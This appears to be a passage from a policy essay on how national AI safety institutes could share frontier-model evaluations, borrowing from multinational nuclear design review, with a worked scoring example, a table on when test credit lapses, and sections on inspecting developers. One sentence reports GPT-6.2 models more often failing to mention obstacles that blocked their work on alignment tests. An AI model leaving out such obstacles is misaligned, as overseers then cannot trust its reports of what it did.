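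The three institutes divide the work, with A testing hacking, B testing biology and C testing fraud. Each then spends one week checking each of the other two sets of results, which brings each institute's total to five weeks. C's fraud results in its own language cannot replace tests in the other languages, so A and B each spend a sixth week testing fraud in theirs. The three institutes spend 17 team-weeks, compared with 27 if each had done everything itself.

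Institute A sets 60 hacking tasks and gives the model ten attempts at each. With basic instructions, the model solves 24 tasks (40%). After the team improves the prompts and tools, the model solves 33 (55%). If A had stopped at the first result, B would have accepted a misleadingly low figure. The rules therefore require a record of the effort put into improving the model's performance.

B reruns 20 tasks chosen at random. If the model solves 55% of such tasks, B should expect 11 successes, but chance alone would put the count anywhere from 7 to 15 about 96% of the time. The rerun would therefore reveal a badly broken test but could easily miss a smaller error. So B also compares the results task by task and reads the transcripts of A's 27 failures. Faults in the simulated computers caused six of them. If the model could have solved all six tasks, its true score would be 39 out of 60, or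 65%.

Suppose the institutes had agreed beforehand that a model scoring 60% or more would need stronger safeguards. The 55% result is below that threshold, but B cannot rely on it until A fixes the six tasks and reruns them. C can use both A's test and B's check, though it should read some of the transcripts itself.

The developer begins to change the model after releasing it. The institutes could agree in advance how each kind of change affects the credit.

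| Change after the test | Results that still count | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New safeguards, same weights | Abilities measured with safeguards off | The safeguards |
| Further training, so new weights | None automatically | A short set of tasks from every subject, then a full test wherever scores move or were near a limit |
| New tool, or more computing per answer | Tasks the model could already do | Tasks it failed |
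| Better prompting method discovered elsewhere, same model | Tasks the model could already do | Tasks it failed |
| Launch in a new language or country | Abilities shown in the original languages | Local language and legal tests |

New weights should always void the credit, even when the developer describes the update as small. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. An institute that considered only the overall similarity in scores would have missed this change.

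The prompting example differs most from reactor practice, because the credit lapses even though nobody has changed the model. Institutes could let every negative result expire, perhaps at the next release or after three months, whichever comes first.

### Inspecting the developer

Inspectors could visit an AI company to look at its training and testing records and at how it protects model weights and handles incidents. They could also check that the model the company released is the one the institutes tested. MDEP's procedure would work for these inspections, with one institute leading under its own rules. Since there are only a few leading developers, one inspection could be useful to many countries.

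Most institutes have no rules to inspect against. All four findings at the Valinox tube factory cited an American regulation, and the company had to respond. The European Commission could lead an inspection where the AI Act gives it the power. Elsewhere, institutes would have to rely on developers' promises. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so they could easily refuse.

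Hatz describes proposals for private auditors to examine a company's governance and security under public supervision, while public bodies run the tests that matter most for safety. MDEP's record supports this arrangement, because its members carried out only four multinational inspections in 15 years, far too few to keep up with companies that change their products every few months. A joint team could read the auditors' reports and visit companies only after serious incidents or when there are gaps in the evidence.

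Areva's auditor judged Creusot Forge fairly favourably before the irregular files were discovered, which shows the danger of relying on an auditor that the company hires. AI auditors should be free to report directly to the institutes and should compare the company's summaries with the original logs. The confidential whistleblower channels that governments promised in Paris may help even more, because an employee is likely to know about an altered test record long before an inspector does.

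### Leaving the decision to each country

MDEP could leave decisions to its members because each had to decide whether to approve a reactor design. *Catastrophic Liability* describes nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, and safety cases as a method the AI industry could borrow. Applicants have to make a convincing nuclear safety case because they need the regulator's approval. An AI institute without approval power must gather much of the evidence itself, and the developer can release the model before the safety case is settled.

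In the invented case above, the three governments could hold identical evidence but differ greatly in their power to act on it. If B had powers like the European Commission's, it could restrict the model. A might be able to put informal pressure on the company, and C might be able only to publish a warning. Joint testing improves the evidence for all three, but it gives A and C no new powers.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends national regulation alongside an international body, and likens the institutes' work to IAEA safeguards. MDEP is a closer comparison, because its members discussed whether a design was safe, while safeguards inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. For joint testing, national regulation is more urgent than the international body, since it would give more institutes a decision in which to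 use the results.

The 21 countries that signed the September call want UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI abilities cross agreed thresholds. This proposal is closer to Nils Diaz's original plan for multinational approval than to MDEP. According to Hatz, critics of an "IAEA for AI" point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software that changes quickly. A forum like MDEP avoids these problems by leaving enforcement to its members, so it depends on those members having rules to enforce.

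National decisions also give less protection against AI than against a bad reactor design. A country can keep the EPR off its territory by rejecting it, but a country that blocks an AI model can still suffer a cyberattack by someone using the model abroad. If the developer has published the weights, people inside the country can probably obtain the model too. The most important decision is usually the one the developer or its home government makes before release.

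Other countries therefore need a way to raise doubts with the home government early, much as Britain's regulator sent its concerns about the EPR to its French counterpart. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) partly provides this by committing Britain and Canada to share information on frontier AI risks and explore co-ordinated evaluations. A similar agreement with the United States would cover more of the leading developers. To be of much use, it would have to specify what happens if a foreign institute's question is still unanswered on the planned release date.
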